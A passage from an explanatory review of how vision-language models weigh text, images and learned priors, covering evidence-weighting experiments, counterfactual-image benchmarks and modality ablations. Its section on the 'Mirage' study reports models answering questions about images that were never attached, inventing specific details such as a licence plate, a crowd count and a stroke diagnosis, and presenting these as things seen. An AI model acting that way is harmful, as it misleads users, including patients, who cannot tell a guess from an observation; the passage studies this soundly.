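This is the calibrated observer, with both evidence weights equal to 1. Barua and colleagues let the two weights vary:

s = π₀ + β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V

They fit one pair of weights to all the questions in a dataset, so a hard-to-read image changes e_V but not the weight β_V.

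e_T is the model's log-odds with the text alone minus π₀, and e_V is calculated the same way from the image. Each question therefore takes four runs: with the question alone, with the text added, with the image added, and with both. The first three runs supply everything on the right-hand side of the formula except the weights, and the fourth shows whether the prediction was correct.

### Testing the rule on 2,765 conflicts

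Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 questions, each paired with a text and an image that conflict. They drew 1,000 from DocVQA, which covers scanned documents, 1,000 from VQAv2, which uses everyday photographs, and 765 from RealworldQA, which uses real-world scenes. They reused Deng and colleagues' false passages for the first two datasets and had Gemini 3 Flash write new ones for the third. They aim only to predict which answer a model will prefer, and they treat neither as correct.

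They ran four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. To vary the evidence, they blurred each image at six levels, from no blur to a radius of 32 pixels, and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the words in each passage with random ones. Combining the blur and replacement levels gives 36 conditions for each question.

As expected, blurring the image pushed models towards the text, and scrambling the text pushed them towards the image. With scanned documents, a blur of 2 pixels was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B's average preference from the image to the text, presumably because small print quickly becomes illegible. The change was more gradual with the other two kinds of picture.

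In a stricter test, Barua and colleagues fitted the weights only on the 11 of 36 conditions that degrade at most one input. They then used those weights to predict the models' preferences in the other 25, where both inputs are degraded, on questions they hadn't used for fitting. The prediction should fail if the two kinds of evidence don't add together as the formula requires.

For comparison, they made the same predictions with four other rules. The table gives R², the share of the variance in the models' log-odds that each rule explains, averaged over the three datasets.

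| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident input | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| **Add the evidence, two fitted weights** | **0.85** | **0.80** | **0.69** | **0.86** |
| Two weights plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Two weights, free prior weight and constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

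The two-weight rule clearly beats the rule of following the more confident input, so these models blend their inputs. It also clearly beats the calibrated rule. The two more flexible rules match it or do very slightly better. In a separate comparison, a random forest, which can learn almost any relationship between the same three measurements and the answer, did at most 0.015 better.

People seem to judge whether sights and sounds have a common cause. If these VLMs did the same with text and images, a passage should lose influence as the image's evidence against it grew, and a rule with an interaction term should fit better. Adding the term did not help, so there is little sign that the models make this judgment, although every false passage in the test was meant to sound as though it belonged with its image.

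Barua and colleagues then degraded the inputs differently. They blacked out a growing share of each image's pixels, and had a language model rewrite each passage in five steps so that it supported its answer less and less. One passage first said that the brand name "Rossignol" was clearly visible on a skier's skis, though the photograph showed Fischer skis. In later versions the name was faint, then only partly legible, and finally absent. Unlike the scrambled passages, the rewritten ones stayed fluent.

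Without refitting, the old weights explained 68 to 85% of the variance in the new conditions, within about two percentage points of weights fitted to those conditions. The weights therefore seem to be fairly stable properties of a model on a given kind of material, rather than the result of a two-parameter formula fitting one kind of noise by luck. The rule worked about as well on three larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma3-12B.

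### Following the text while weighting the image more

The fitted weights help explain the conflicting reports. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave the text only 56 to 68% as much weight as the image on all three datasets. But with clear inputs, Qwen3.5-4B still favored the text's answer on RealworldQA, because the text's evidence was much stronger before weighting. The table shows the average values for Qwen3.5-4B, in natural logarithms.

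| Dataset | e_T | e_V | β_T·e_T | β_V·e_V | π₀ | Predicted s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 4.36 | −3.03 | 2.36 | −2.48 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| VQAv2 | 6.13 | −3.01 | 2.61 | −2.28 | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| RealworldQA | 4.77 | −1.65 | 2.27 | −1.17 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

On DocVQA, the heavier weight on the image almost exactly cancels the text's advantage. On RealworldQA, the image also gets more weight (0.71, against 0.48 for the text), but the text's evidence is nearly three times as strong, so the predicted odds still favour the text by about 2.7 to 1. With equal weights of 1, they would have been about 20 to 1.

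Across all four models and three datasets, the text's evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image's. This is unsurprising because the passages state their answers outright, whereas a model has to identify the image's answer from visual details. Some of the difference also comes from models misreading images. The models preferred the text's answer on 92 to 96% of questions when given only the text, but preferred the image's answer on only 69 to 91% when given only the image. In the remaining image-only cases, either the model failed to recognize the answer or the image was ambiguous.

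Studies that found models favouring text and studies that found models favouring images may therefore have observed the same rule. Pezeshkpour and colleagues saw models move towards the image on harder problems. A rule with fixed weights would produce this shift if the formula became less informative to the model as it got longer, but the weights might have changed too. Finding out would require measuring e_T and e_V at each level of difficulty.

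Larger models may also weigh the image a little more heavily. For Gemma3, the ratio of the text's weight to the image's ranged from 0.96 to 1.27 in the 4B model and from 0.80 to 0.90 in the 12B model. The ratio also fell between the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but barely changed between the 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5. Deng and colleagues similarly found that LLaVA-NeXT relied somewhat less on false text as it grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters.

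Models may still have blind faith in text, because the evidence strength e_T is the model's own estimate of how much the passage should count, and that estimate may be too high. On RealworldQA, adding the passage alone multiplied Qwen3.5-4B's odds by about 118 (the exponential of 4.77). If only two answers were possible, a source that is wrong one time in ten would justify a factor of 9, and a factor of 118 would require a source that is wrong less than once in a hundred times.

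The fitted weights can't reflect an excess of this kind, because it is already in e_T. Barua and colleagues found that any such excess mostly doesn't come from the step that combines the inputs. Their experiment has no error rate that would show whether the models overrate text at all.

### How far to trust the fitted weights

In the fits to individual questions, every weight was below 1, as if each input had less influence when the other was present. This is probably partly an artefact, because random error in a measured quantity pulls its fitted coefficient towards zero, and each e_T and e_V comes from just two runs of the model with particular wording.

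When Barua and colleagues averaged over questions before fitting, which should remove much of this error, the weights rose. For Gemma3-4B on VQAv2, they rose from 0.70 and 0.67 to 1.06 and 1.03, which is roughly calibrated. The weights on text for Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash stayed well below 1 under both methods. The finding that these two models favour the image is therefore robust, while some of the smaller leanings in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 depend on the method.

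The log-odds are also sensitive to formatting. Gemma3-4B sometimes gave almost no probability to "no" because it was more likely to write "No". Barua and colleagues addressed this by making its reply begin with "The answer is". In a check of 90 questions, this raised the median combined probability of the two candidate answers from about 3 in 100 million to 0.6. The log-odds therefore need careful interpretation, and their sensitivity to formatting may be one reason the rule fits Gemma3 less well.

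Users also see a model's answer, not its log-odds. When the four models reasoned in words about a sample of the conflicts and then chose between the two answers, their choices matched the sign of s in 75 to 82% of the cases where they chose consistently. For the third of cases with the strongest preferences, they matched in 82 to 94%. The two-weight rule therefore describes a model's immediate preference well but predicts its answer after reasoning less accurately.

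A good fit doesn't mean that the models weigh evidence well. The calibrated rule, which is optimal if the evidence strengths are right, predicted the models' behaviour much worse than the rule with free weights. Barua and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the models are optimal or rational. Testing whether they are requires questions with a correct answer.

### When both inputs describe the same thing

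*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) introduces BayesBench, a benchmark modelled on experiments with human observers. Models estimate where a marker lies on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, or how long a transcribed conversation lasted. The first three tasks come as text, as an image or as both, with the lines drawn in keyboard characters for the text version. When a model gets both, the two inputs agree, so the best strategy is to weight each by its reliability.

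Ma and colleagues tested nine models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Mistral 24B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Phi-4 Multimodal and Gemma 3 4B. Each model saw its recent trials and answers, so it could learn what range of values to expect. As people do in such experiments, models often gave estimates too close to the middle of the range.

They described the answers with three kinds of observer:

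- A linear observer's estimate is a straight-line function of the true value x, that is, wx + b.
- A static Bayesian observer averages x with a fixed prior mean, weighting each by its reliability.
- A sequential Bayesian observer does the same but updates its expectation after every trial, using a standard method called a Kalman filter.

The first two are hard to tell apart. If the static observer's weight on its prior is w_p, its estimate is (1 − w_p)x + w_p × (prior mean), which is also a straight line in x. A model could produce the same line by always shifting its answers towards a fixed number, without representing uncertainty.

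Ma and colleagues therefore tested whether w_p changes when it should. They made five changes to the experiment that should each make an observer rely more on its prior: telling the model that the data were noisy and that it should act like a Bayesian observer, telling it the range of recent values, blurring all the images, blurring them more as the trials went on, and letting it see more of its past trials. A model scores +1 if w_p stays the same or rises, −1 if it falls, and 0 if it goes above 0.9, since the model is then practically ignoring what it has been shown. The sum over the five changes and three tasks is the Bayesian Consistency Score, which ranges from −15 to +15.

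More accurate models tended to score higher. GPT-5 Mini scored about 12 and Llama 4 Maverick about 11, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored below 1. The score is fairly crude, both because it counts only the direction of a model's adjustment, so a tiny adjustment scores as high as the right one, and because one of the five changes is an explicit instruction on how to behave.

GPT-5 Mini shows why the size of an adjustment matters. On the path task, its error was 0.01 from the text alone and 0.2 from the image alone, where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. If these errors are treated as standard deviations, inverse-variance weighting would give the image about 0.25% of the total weight, so the combined estimate should have been almost identical to the text-only one. But the image still shifted GPT-5 Mini's answers away from the text-only estimate. GPT-5 Mini was therefore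 among the least efficient models at combining its inputs, even though it had the highest consistency score.

This case is somewhat unusual, because Ma and colleagues couldn't switch off GPT-5 Mini's reasoning completely, and they attribute its near-perfect score on text to what was left of it. Llama 4 Maverick had the opposite result, doing better with both inputs than the best weighted average of its separate text and image estimates. That is possible because the weighted average is optimal only among linear rules, and a model that sees the text and the image together may be able to use one to interpret the other.

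Like GPT-5 Mini, other vision-language models (VLMs) adjust too little. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave six VLMs conflicting text and images and measured how much the weight on each input changed with its reliability. The models generally gave more weight to the more reliable input, but the change was only 11 to 82% as steep as an ideal observer's. Many answers simply copied the text.

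### A passage is not a prior

None of these experiments shows a language prior overruling an image. A passage in the prompt is evidence, like the picture, and belongs in e_T, while what the model learned about skies or bananas in training belongs in π₀. A model could be easily misled by a false caption and still correctly report a blue banana when there is no caption, or the reverse.

Barua and colleagues measured priors, but these had little effect on average in their data. With clear inputs, the mean prior π₀ was between −0.55 and 0.69 for every model and dataset, while the mean e_T ranged from 3.2 to 12.0. Individual questions had stronger priors, but the study's design did not make the prior favour one side.

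When they let the data decide how much the prior should count, three of the four models gave it a weight close to the 1 that Bayes' rule requires. Qwen3.5-4B gave it 0.53 to 0.66. Once this model had a text and an image, it relied on its prior *less* than it should have, which is the opposite of the blue banana error. (A noisy measurement of the prior might also produce a low figure.)

Extending this to cases where the prior is strong would be risky, because Barua and colleagues systematically varied the evidence but not the priors. A direct test would vary the strength of the prior while keeping image quality fixed, for instance by comparing a blue banana with a blue mug.

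## Images that contradict what the model has learned

Testing a model's prior directly requires images that support one answer while what the model has learned supports another. Researchers make these images, usually called counterfactual images, by altering pictures to contradict common knowledge, for example by giving a chicken a third leg.

If a model is asked how many legs a chicken has in a picture that shows three, it can give the correct answer, "three", the usual answer, "two", which is right for almost any other chicken, or an ordinary miscount, such as "four". A picture of a normal chicken can't separate the correct answer from the usual one, because both are "two" and a model can say that without looking.

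A model that is just bad at counting should sometimes say "four". If nearly all its errors are "two", they probably come from the prior. As with the blue banana, though, the answers alone don't show whether the evidence in the image was weak or the model gave it too little weight.

*ROME* (Zhou, Lai et al., 2023) introduced an early set of images that contradict what models have learned, showing objects with unusual colours, shapes, materials, sizes or positions. Most of the models tested were largely unable to interpret them.

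### Five-legged pumas and four-striped shoes

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all released in the first half of 2025, on images altered to contradict what the models had learned. The images showed 91 kinds of animal with an extra leg, shoes and cars with changed brand logos, flags with a star or stripe added or removed, chess boards with a piece removed or replaced, and game boards with a row or column added or removed. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

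All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. In the main test, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers were the usual ones. The table gives the percentages for six of the seven tasks. It leaves out optical illusions because those questions have only two possible answers, so every error on an altered illusion is the usual answer.

| What the models counted | Correct | Usual answer | Other error |
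|---|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2.1 | 94.1 | 3.7 |
| Parts of logos | 6.1 | 93.0 | 0.9 |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3 | 88.9 | 1.8 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 | 67.9 | 5.8 |
| Rows and columns of boards | 2.3 | 93.5 | 4.3 |
| Marks in a patterned grid | 22.4 | 43.5 | 34.1 |

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a pattern, then changed one cell. These grids make a useful comparison because the models can't have learned any facts about them. The models often gave the number that fit the pattern, but a third of their answers were ordinary miscounts, compared with 1 to 6% for the familiar subjects.

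Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, which suggests that part of the prior comes from text. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, barely helped. The slightly newer Grok-4 did no better, answering correctly 18% of the time and giving the usual answer 64% of the time. People under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures must be hard for people too.

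### One question, three pictures

In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) required that the usual answer to a good test item be very probable without the image and the correct answer very improbable, and that the image reverse this. They judged both conditions by what people would expect.

The ViLP benchmark (2025) has 300 questions with three pictures each. One question asks for the shape of a large soccer ball, which is a sphere in one picture, a cube in another and a torus in the third. A model that ignored the pictures would give the same answer three times and be right at most once. People scored 98% and GPT-4o scored 66%. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) similarly pairs a video clip in which events unfold as expected with one in which they don't, so the same expectation can't be right for both.

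However, each ViLP question opens with a fact that supports the usual answer. One begins "Camels have humps" and then asks which animal in the image stores fat in its humps. GPT-4o and three other models answered "camel" even when the picture showed a horse or a tiger with humps. The opening sentence may have contributed to these errors, since models also give weight to text in the prompt.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *V-FAT*, tried to separate these two influences. Their benchmark, published in January 2026, has 4,026 items at three levels:

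- Level 1 pairs an odd image with a neutral question.
- Level 2 pairs an ordinary image with a prompt that misdescribes it.
- Level 3 pairs an odd image with a prompt that asserts the usual answer.

If the prior and the prompt both add to the log-odds, models should do worse at level 3 than at level 1. All 12 models did worse when they answered in their own words. GPT-5.1 fell from 69% to 66%, Gemini 3 Flash from 80% to 77%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 62% to 49%. The pattern was weaker in multiple choice, where ten models' scores fell but Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92% to 95% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 80% to 82%.

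Wang, He and colleagues also report a Visual Robustness Score, which they designed to penalise lucky guesses. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy A and resistance R, where R is the share of answers that avoid the wrong answer suggested by the text or the prior:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

The score doesn't work quite as they describe. A correct answer always avoids the suggested wrong one, so neither R nor the score can be lower than accuracy (A). Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If all its errors are the suggested answer, R is 0.6 and the score is 0.60. If none are, R is 1 and the score is 0.75. The score therefore gives partial credit for errors other than the suggested answer and does not penalize guessing. With only two options, it equals accuracy.

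### Scenes that models reject as impossible

An image can contradict expectations by changing one detail of a familiar object, or by reversing who does what to whom. *Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 generated scenes with reversed roles, including a rabbit chasing a tiger and a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. A model must choose between a sentence that describes the scene and the same sentence with the usual roles restored.

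Five people averaged 95%, taking about four seconds per question. Among proprietary models, Grok-4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89%, Claude Opus 4.6 86% and GPT-5.4 81%. Eight open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters scored only 33 to 48% when they answered directly. Random choice between two sentences would score about 50%. Most of these open-weight models scored well below that, so they picked the normal sentence more often than a model with no preference would. Ling and colleagues (2026) nevertheless describe these scores as chance level.

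There is good evidence that perception wasn't the main problem for Qwen3-VL-8B. Ling and colleagues had each model describe the picture, then gave only the description and the question to stronger models. Using Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions, the stronger models chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B itself when it answered from the picture. It had evidently identified who was doing what in many of the scenes but then gave answers that contradicted this. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's descriptions led to only 55% correct choices, so that model may well have missed the roles altogether.

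Asking the models to reason step by step usually helped. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 38% to 64% and Gemma 3 12B from 36% to 54%, although LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell slightly. When models answered directly, their errors tended to come from appealing to what usually happens or mixing up the roles. When they reasoned first, the remaining errors more often came from dismissing the scene as absurd or physically impossible, and some models reached the right sentence in their reasoning but then picked the other one. Reasoning gives a model more chances to use the picture, but it also lets the model argue from its prior against what the picture shows.

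### Scores from the second half of 2026

*InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026 with simulated videos in which gravity, friction, bounciness, air resistance or a sideways force could differ from normal. One task asks which of these has changed and always gives four options, including "normal physics", meaning that nothing has. When something has changed, "normal physics" is one of three wrong options, so a model choosing among them at random would pick it a third of the time.

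The table shows percentages for the altered videos. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct | "Normal physics" | Share of errors that were "normal physics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 10 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53 | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34 | 21 | 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31 | 35 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26 | 33 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21 | 64 | 81 |

Qwen3.8-27B's errors lean toward the usual answer, like those of the models that miscounted legs. GPT-5.6 Sol also makes many errors, but they lean away from the usual answer, so they look like ordinary misreadings. Such misreadings are unsurprising because each model received only 12 frames per video. The comparison between companies is uneven because the OpenAI models could write up to 16,000 tokens per answer and the others only 256.

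Still images also remain difficult for models. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, from November 2026, reports accuracy of about 60% for the best proprietary model tested and 96% for people on 4,698 questions about generated scenes such as burning ice. Some of the tested models, such as GPT-4.1, are older, so the results are weak evidence about the latest systems.

### Same picture, different words

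Altering a picture changes both the evidence and the correct answer. An alternative is to keep the same picture and change only the wording, so that any difference in the answers must come from the text.

In September 2026, Fang and colleagues reworded their missing-word captions to weaken the model's expectation while keeping the facts the same. In a caption about a girl smelling a mushroom, for example, they changed "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". They collected 100 pairs of original and reworded captions for each of five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 families. In these pairs, the model answered direct questions about the picture correctly under both wordings, but weakening the prior could change the word it filled in.

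Fang and colleagues selected the pairs, so the pairs show that the prior can change a decision but not how often it does. A separate comparison suggests that it rarely does once a model has read the picture correctly. On items where the models had answered every question about the picture correctly, they completed 93 to 98% of captions correctly when their prior for the wrong word was weaker than 99 to 1, and 90 to 96% when it was stronger. Accuracy fell in all five models, by 2 to 8 points, but some of the groups had only about 50 items.

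Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, varied the wording on a larger scale in June 2026. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each of 540 images that already had one. For the hardest version it saw only the image, so the new question couldn't inherit hints from the old one. All 11 models did much worse on this version:

| Model | Original question | Question written from the image |
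|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 33% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 50% | 10% |

The drop is doubtful evidence that models had been relying on the text, although Singla and colleagues read it as a first sign of this. Keeping the image fixed isolates the effect of wording only if the questions are equally difficult, and the new ones are harder. Claude rated their average difficulty at 4.1 out of 5, against 2.5 for the originals, and human reviewers corrected 43% of the answers that Gemini had supplied for the new questions. Without the image, the six open-weight models that Singla and colleagues checked answered only 5 to 9% of the *original* questions correctly, so the text alone can't have been supplying many of the answers.

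### Could the models see the change?

Altered images may be hard to read for reasons unrelated to priors. An extra leg can be thin, partly hidden, or so poorly rendered by the image generator that it looks more like a smudge. In the counting test, models answered correctly for 18% of altered shoe logos but only 0.4% of altered car logos, which are usually smaller in the picture.

The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't show that the models can count, because a model that can't count legs will still answer that a normal puma has four. Counting is a known weakness of VLMs. Two models trained specifically to count, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36% on the altered images, twice the score of the five larger commercial models, so part of the problem is poor counting.

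Vo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds, so that a logo, for instance, no longer appeared on a shoe. Average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35%. The models had therefore been able to count many of these items, and the familiar setting had led them astray. But ordinary errors also rose, from 7% to 27%. Of the 41 points by which usual answers fell, only about half turned into correct answers. The rest became miscounts, which suggests that in many pictures the usual answer had been covering for a model that couldn't count the parts anyway. (Cropping may also have made some objects easier to see.)

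Both explanations are therefore partly right. Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions are better evidence of a prior overruling what a model has seen, because they test perception on the same pictures without making the model choose between the two sentences.

### Models don't all expect the same thing

Most of these tests assume that every model has the same prior as people, but *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that this is often wrong. Six models shared fewer than 80% of their usual answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's usual answer for the color of a dolphin was pink, so a picture of a pink dolphin wouldn't contradict its prior. Models could answer more than 15% of the items in existing benchmarks correctly without the image, partly because their priors differ from people's, partly by luck, and partly because questions such as "What is unusual about the color of the rose?" reveal that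 the color is unusual.

The two models had very different priors about the physics videos. Without any frames, Qwen3.8-27B chose "normal physics" for 95% of the altered items, while GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 3%. Luna's low rate of "normal physics" answers with the video therefore doesn't show that it resists this prior, because it barely had the prior in the first place.

In October 2026 Ma, Zhuang and colleagues released ViSiP-Bench, which measures each model's own prior. It has 4,500 images of rare but possible scenes, some of them real photographs, each with a four-option question. Each model first answers the questions without the images. The researchers drop the questions it gets right, then show it the images for the rest and count how often it repeats its earlier answer.

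GPT-5.5 repeated its earlier answer on 26% of items and was correct on 70%. Gemini 3 Flash repeated its answer on 29%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30%, and the 21 open-weight models on between 30% and 72%. About 87% of GPT-5.5's errors therefore matched its earlier answer, compared with 33% if its errors were random. The effect remains large in a 2026 model when measured against the right prior, which is the model's own earlier answer.

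In tests by Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, larger models mostly repeated answers less often overall. Repeated answers fell from 63% to 37% between the 3B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 52% to 30% between the 2B and 38B versions of InternVL3.5. They still conclude that larger models don't resist their priors better, which fits certain categories of question better than it fits the totals. Vo and colleagues, however, found that larger Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral models gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones on altered logos, animals and boards. Size may both improve vision and strengthen priors, with the net effect depending on the task.

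For open-weight models, ViSiP-Bench also records how far the image shifts the log-odds of the correct answer:

gain = log-odds with the image − log-odds without it

This gain is β times the evidence strength, so it can't separate the two, but it measures how much the image moved the model. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average gain was 10.6 in natural log units, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 40,000, yet the model repeated its prior answer on 43% of items. The image changes the odds enormously on some items and hardly at all on others, and this split grows with model size.

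Step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy here from 51% to 43%, although it had raised the model's accuracy on the role-reversal scenes by 26 points. It may have helped with those scenes because working out who is chasing whom takes several steps. Reading off a single odd detail doesn't, so further reasoning may mostly add arguments for the usual answer.

### When the usual answer is the best guess

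A model may favour the usual answer because that answer is still more probable after accounting for the visual evidence. Suppose that one chicken picture in 10,000 shows three legs, and that a model always detects a third leg when there is one but also mistakes two legs for three in one in 100 pictures of two-legged chickens. When it detects three legs, the Bayes factor is 100 in favour of three. The prior odds are about 10,000 to 1 in favour of two, so the posterior odds are still about 100 to 1 in favour of two.

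Over 10,000 such pictures, a model that always answers "two" makes one mistake, while a model that relies on the image makes about 100. On a benchmark of only three-legged chickens, the first model scores zero and the second is perfect. A low score on altered images can therefore come from a policy that works very well on ordinary ones. Suppressing priors in all cases is also risky. When Ma, Zhuang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a method that penalises prior-driven answers, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 72% to 53%.

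This defence depends on the one-in-100 error rate, though. People also expect chickens to have two legs, but they score 95% or more on most of these tests, because clearly seeing a third leg gives much stronger evidence than 100 to 1. Favouring the usual answer is excusable only if the model's vision is about as unreliable as in the example.

The best answer also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For an inspector, missing a defective part may be a thousand times worse than raising a false alarm. The inspector should then stop the line even when the odds are 100 to 1 against a defect, so a model that reports "normal" because defects are rare is useless for the job.

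After seeing a few five-legged pumas in a row, an ideal observer would also revise its idea of how rare odd pictures are and expect the next picture to be odd. When Vo and colleagues put such examples in the prompt, accuracy didn't improve, and some of the reasoning models questioned whether the examples were valid.

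## What models answer when the image is removed or replaced

A model that counts two legs on a three-legged chicken has probably followed its prior, but the answer doesn't show how well the prior would do without a picture. Researchers can find out with a modality ablation, which removes, blanks or swaps one kind of input and measures what changes. This test needs no careful image editing, so it works on almost any existing set of questions. People often misread the results, though, taking a high score without images as proof that a model ignores the images it does receive.

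### What each ablation tests

| Change to the input | What it tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed | Whether the text is enough to answer | The model may notice and decline |
| Image replaced with black or grey | The same, with the layout of the input intact | Blank pictures are rare in ordinary use |
| Image blurred or partly covered | How much visual detail the answer needs | What remains may be enough |
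| Image swapped for another | Whether the answer follows the picture | The new picture may support the old answer |
| Question removed | Whether the picture and answer options give the answer away | It mostly suits multiple choice |

Results depend on how the image is removed or replaced. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved 17.5% of geometry problems with the diagrams, 9.0% with grey rectangles in their place and 6.8% with no image. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked models whether an object was present and offered "unknown" as an answer. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" about 80% of the time when noise made up three quarters of the picture, but never when there was no picture.

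Researchers have worried for about a decade about questions that can be answered without the picture. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues rebalanced a popular question set whose answers were often predictable from the text. They paired questions with two similar pictures that had different answers. The resulting dataset, VQAv2, later supplied the everyday photographs for Barua and colleagues' experiment. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues rearranged such data so that the most frequent answers in training differed from those in the test. A model that had learned only the frequencies would then do badly.

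In a stricter paired test, Ye and colleagues change one fact in a coordinate plot, keep the question the same, and give credit only if the model answers correctly for both plots. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero. Without images, Gemma 3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions and InternVL3-9B kept about half, but both scored zero on the paired plots.

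Researchers also run ablations on robots by changing the camera images or the instruction.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 topics, from chest X-rays to handwriting. GPT-5 then checked each reply for any mention of a missing image or any sign of doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, showed neither in over 60% of replies on average. The paper calls these replies "mirages". Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100% for most models.

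The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate number, counted 98 people in a crowd and diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, using a prompt that said an image was attached. "Normal" was a common answer, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. Asadi and colleagues describe this as a bias towards disease. It may also be a reasonable guess, since people who want a diagnosis often have symptoms.

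An ideal observer forced to answer without an image would also rely on its prior. The error is presenting that prior as something seen. If a photograph of a mole fails to upload, the patient cannot know that the diagnosis describes a typical mole from the training data. Models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces than in developer interfaces, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that difference.

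A wrong image can cause the same problem. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) tested 14 VLMs on 19,004 examples that included unrelated, blank and noisy images, and found mirage rates of 57 to 75%. Developers can train models to decline to answer in such cases, but *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that wrong images of the expected type were still harder to detect than blank ones.

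### How much of a score survives

Asadi and colleagues then measured how well models do on standard tests without the images. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six tests:

- MMMU-Pro, with university-level questions
- Video-MMMU and Video-MME, about videos
- VQA-RAD, about medical scans
- MicroVQA, about microscope images
- MedXpertQA-MM, with expert medical questions

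On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their scores. The share ranged from 60 to 99% across the tests and was highest on the medical ones.

These percentages include lucky guesses. VQA-RAD uses yes/no questions, so random guessing gets about half of them right. A model that scored 70% with the images would keep about 71% of that score by guessing randomly without them.

To correct for guessing, suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability c of being right. Its accuracy is then

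a = K + (1 − K)c

which gives K = (a − c) / (1 − c). Dividing the K without images by the K with images cancels 1 − c and leaves

retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance)

where "blind" means without the image. Take a model that scores 0.60 with the image and 0.40 without it, on questions with four options. Its uncorrected retention is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Subtracting the 0.25 expected by chance gives 0.15 / 0.35, or 0.43.

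Ye and colleagues applied this formula to Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Before correction, its retention was 0.83 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams. After correction, it was 0.27 on BLINK and 0.66 on MathVerse. The formula is unstable when accuracy with the image is close to chance, because it then divides by a very small number. It also assumes that a model without knowledge guesses evenly among the options, although the model's prior may favour certain wrong answers.

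Asadi and colleagues don't correct for chance, but they published enough counts to make that correction for some of their results. The table assumes five options per question for MedXpertQA-MM and four for MMMU-Pro.

| Test | Model | With image | Blind | Uncorrected retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
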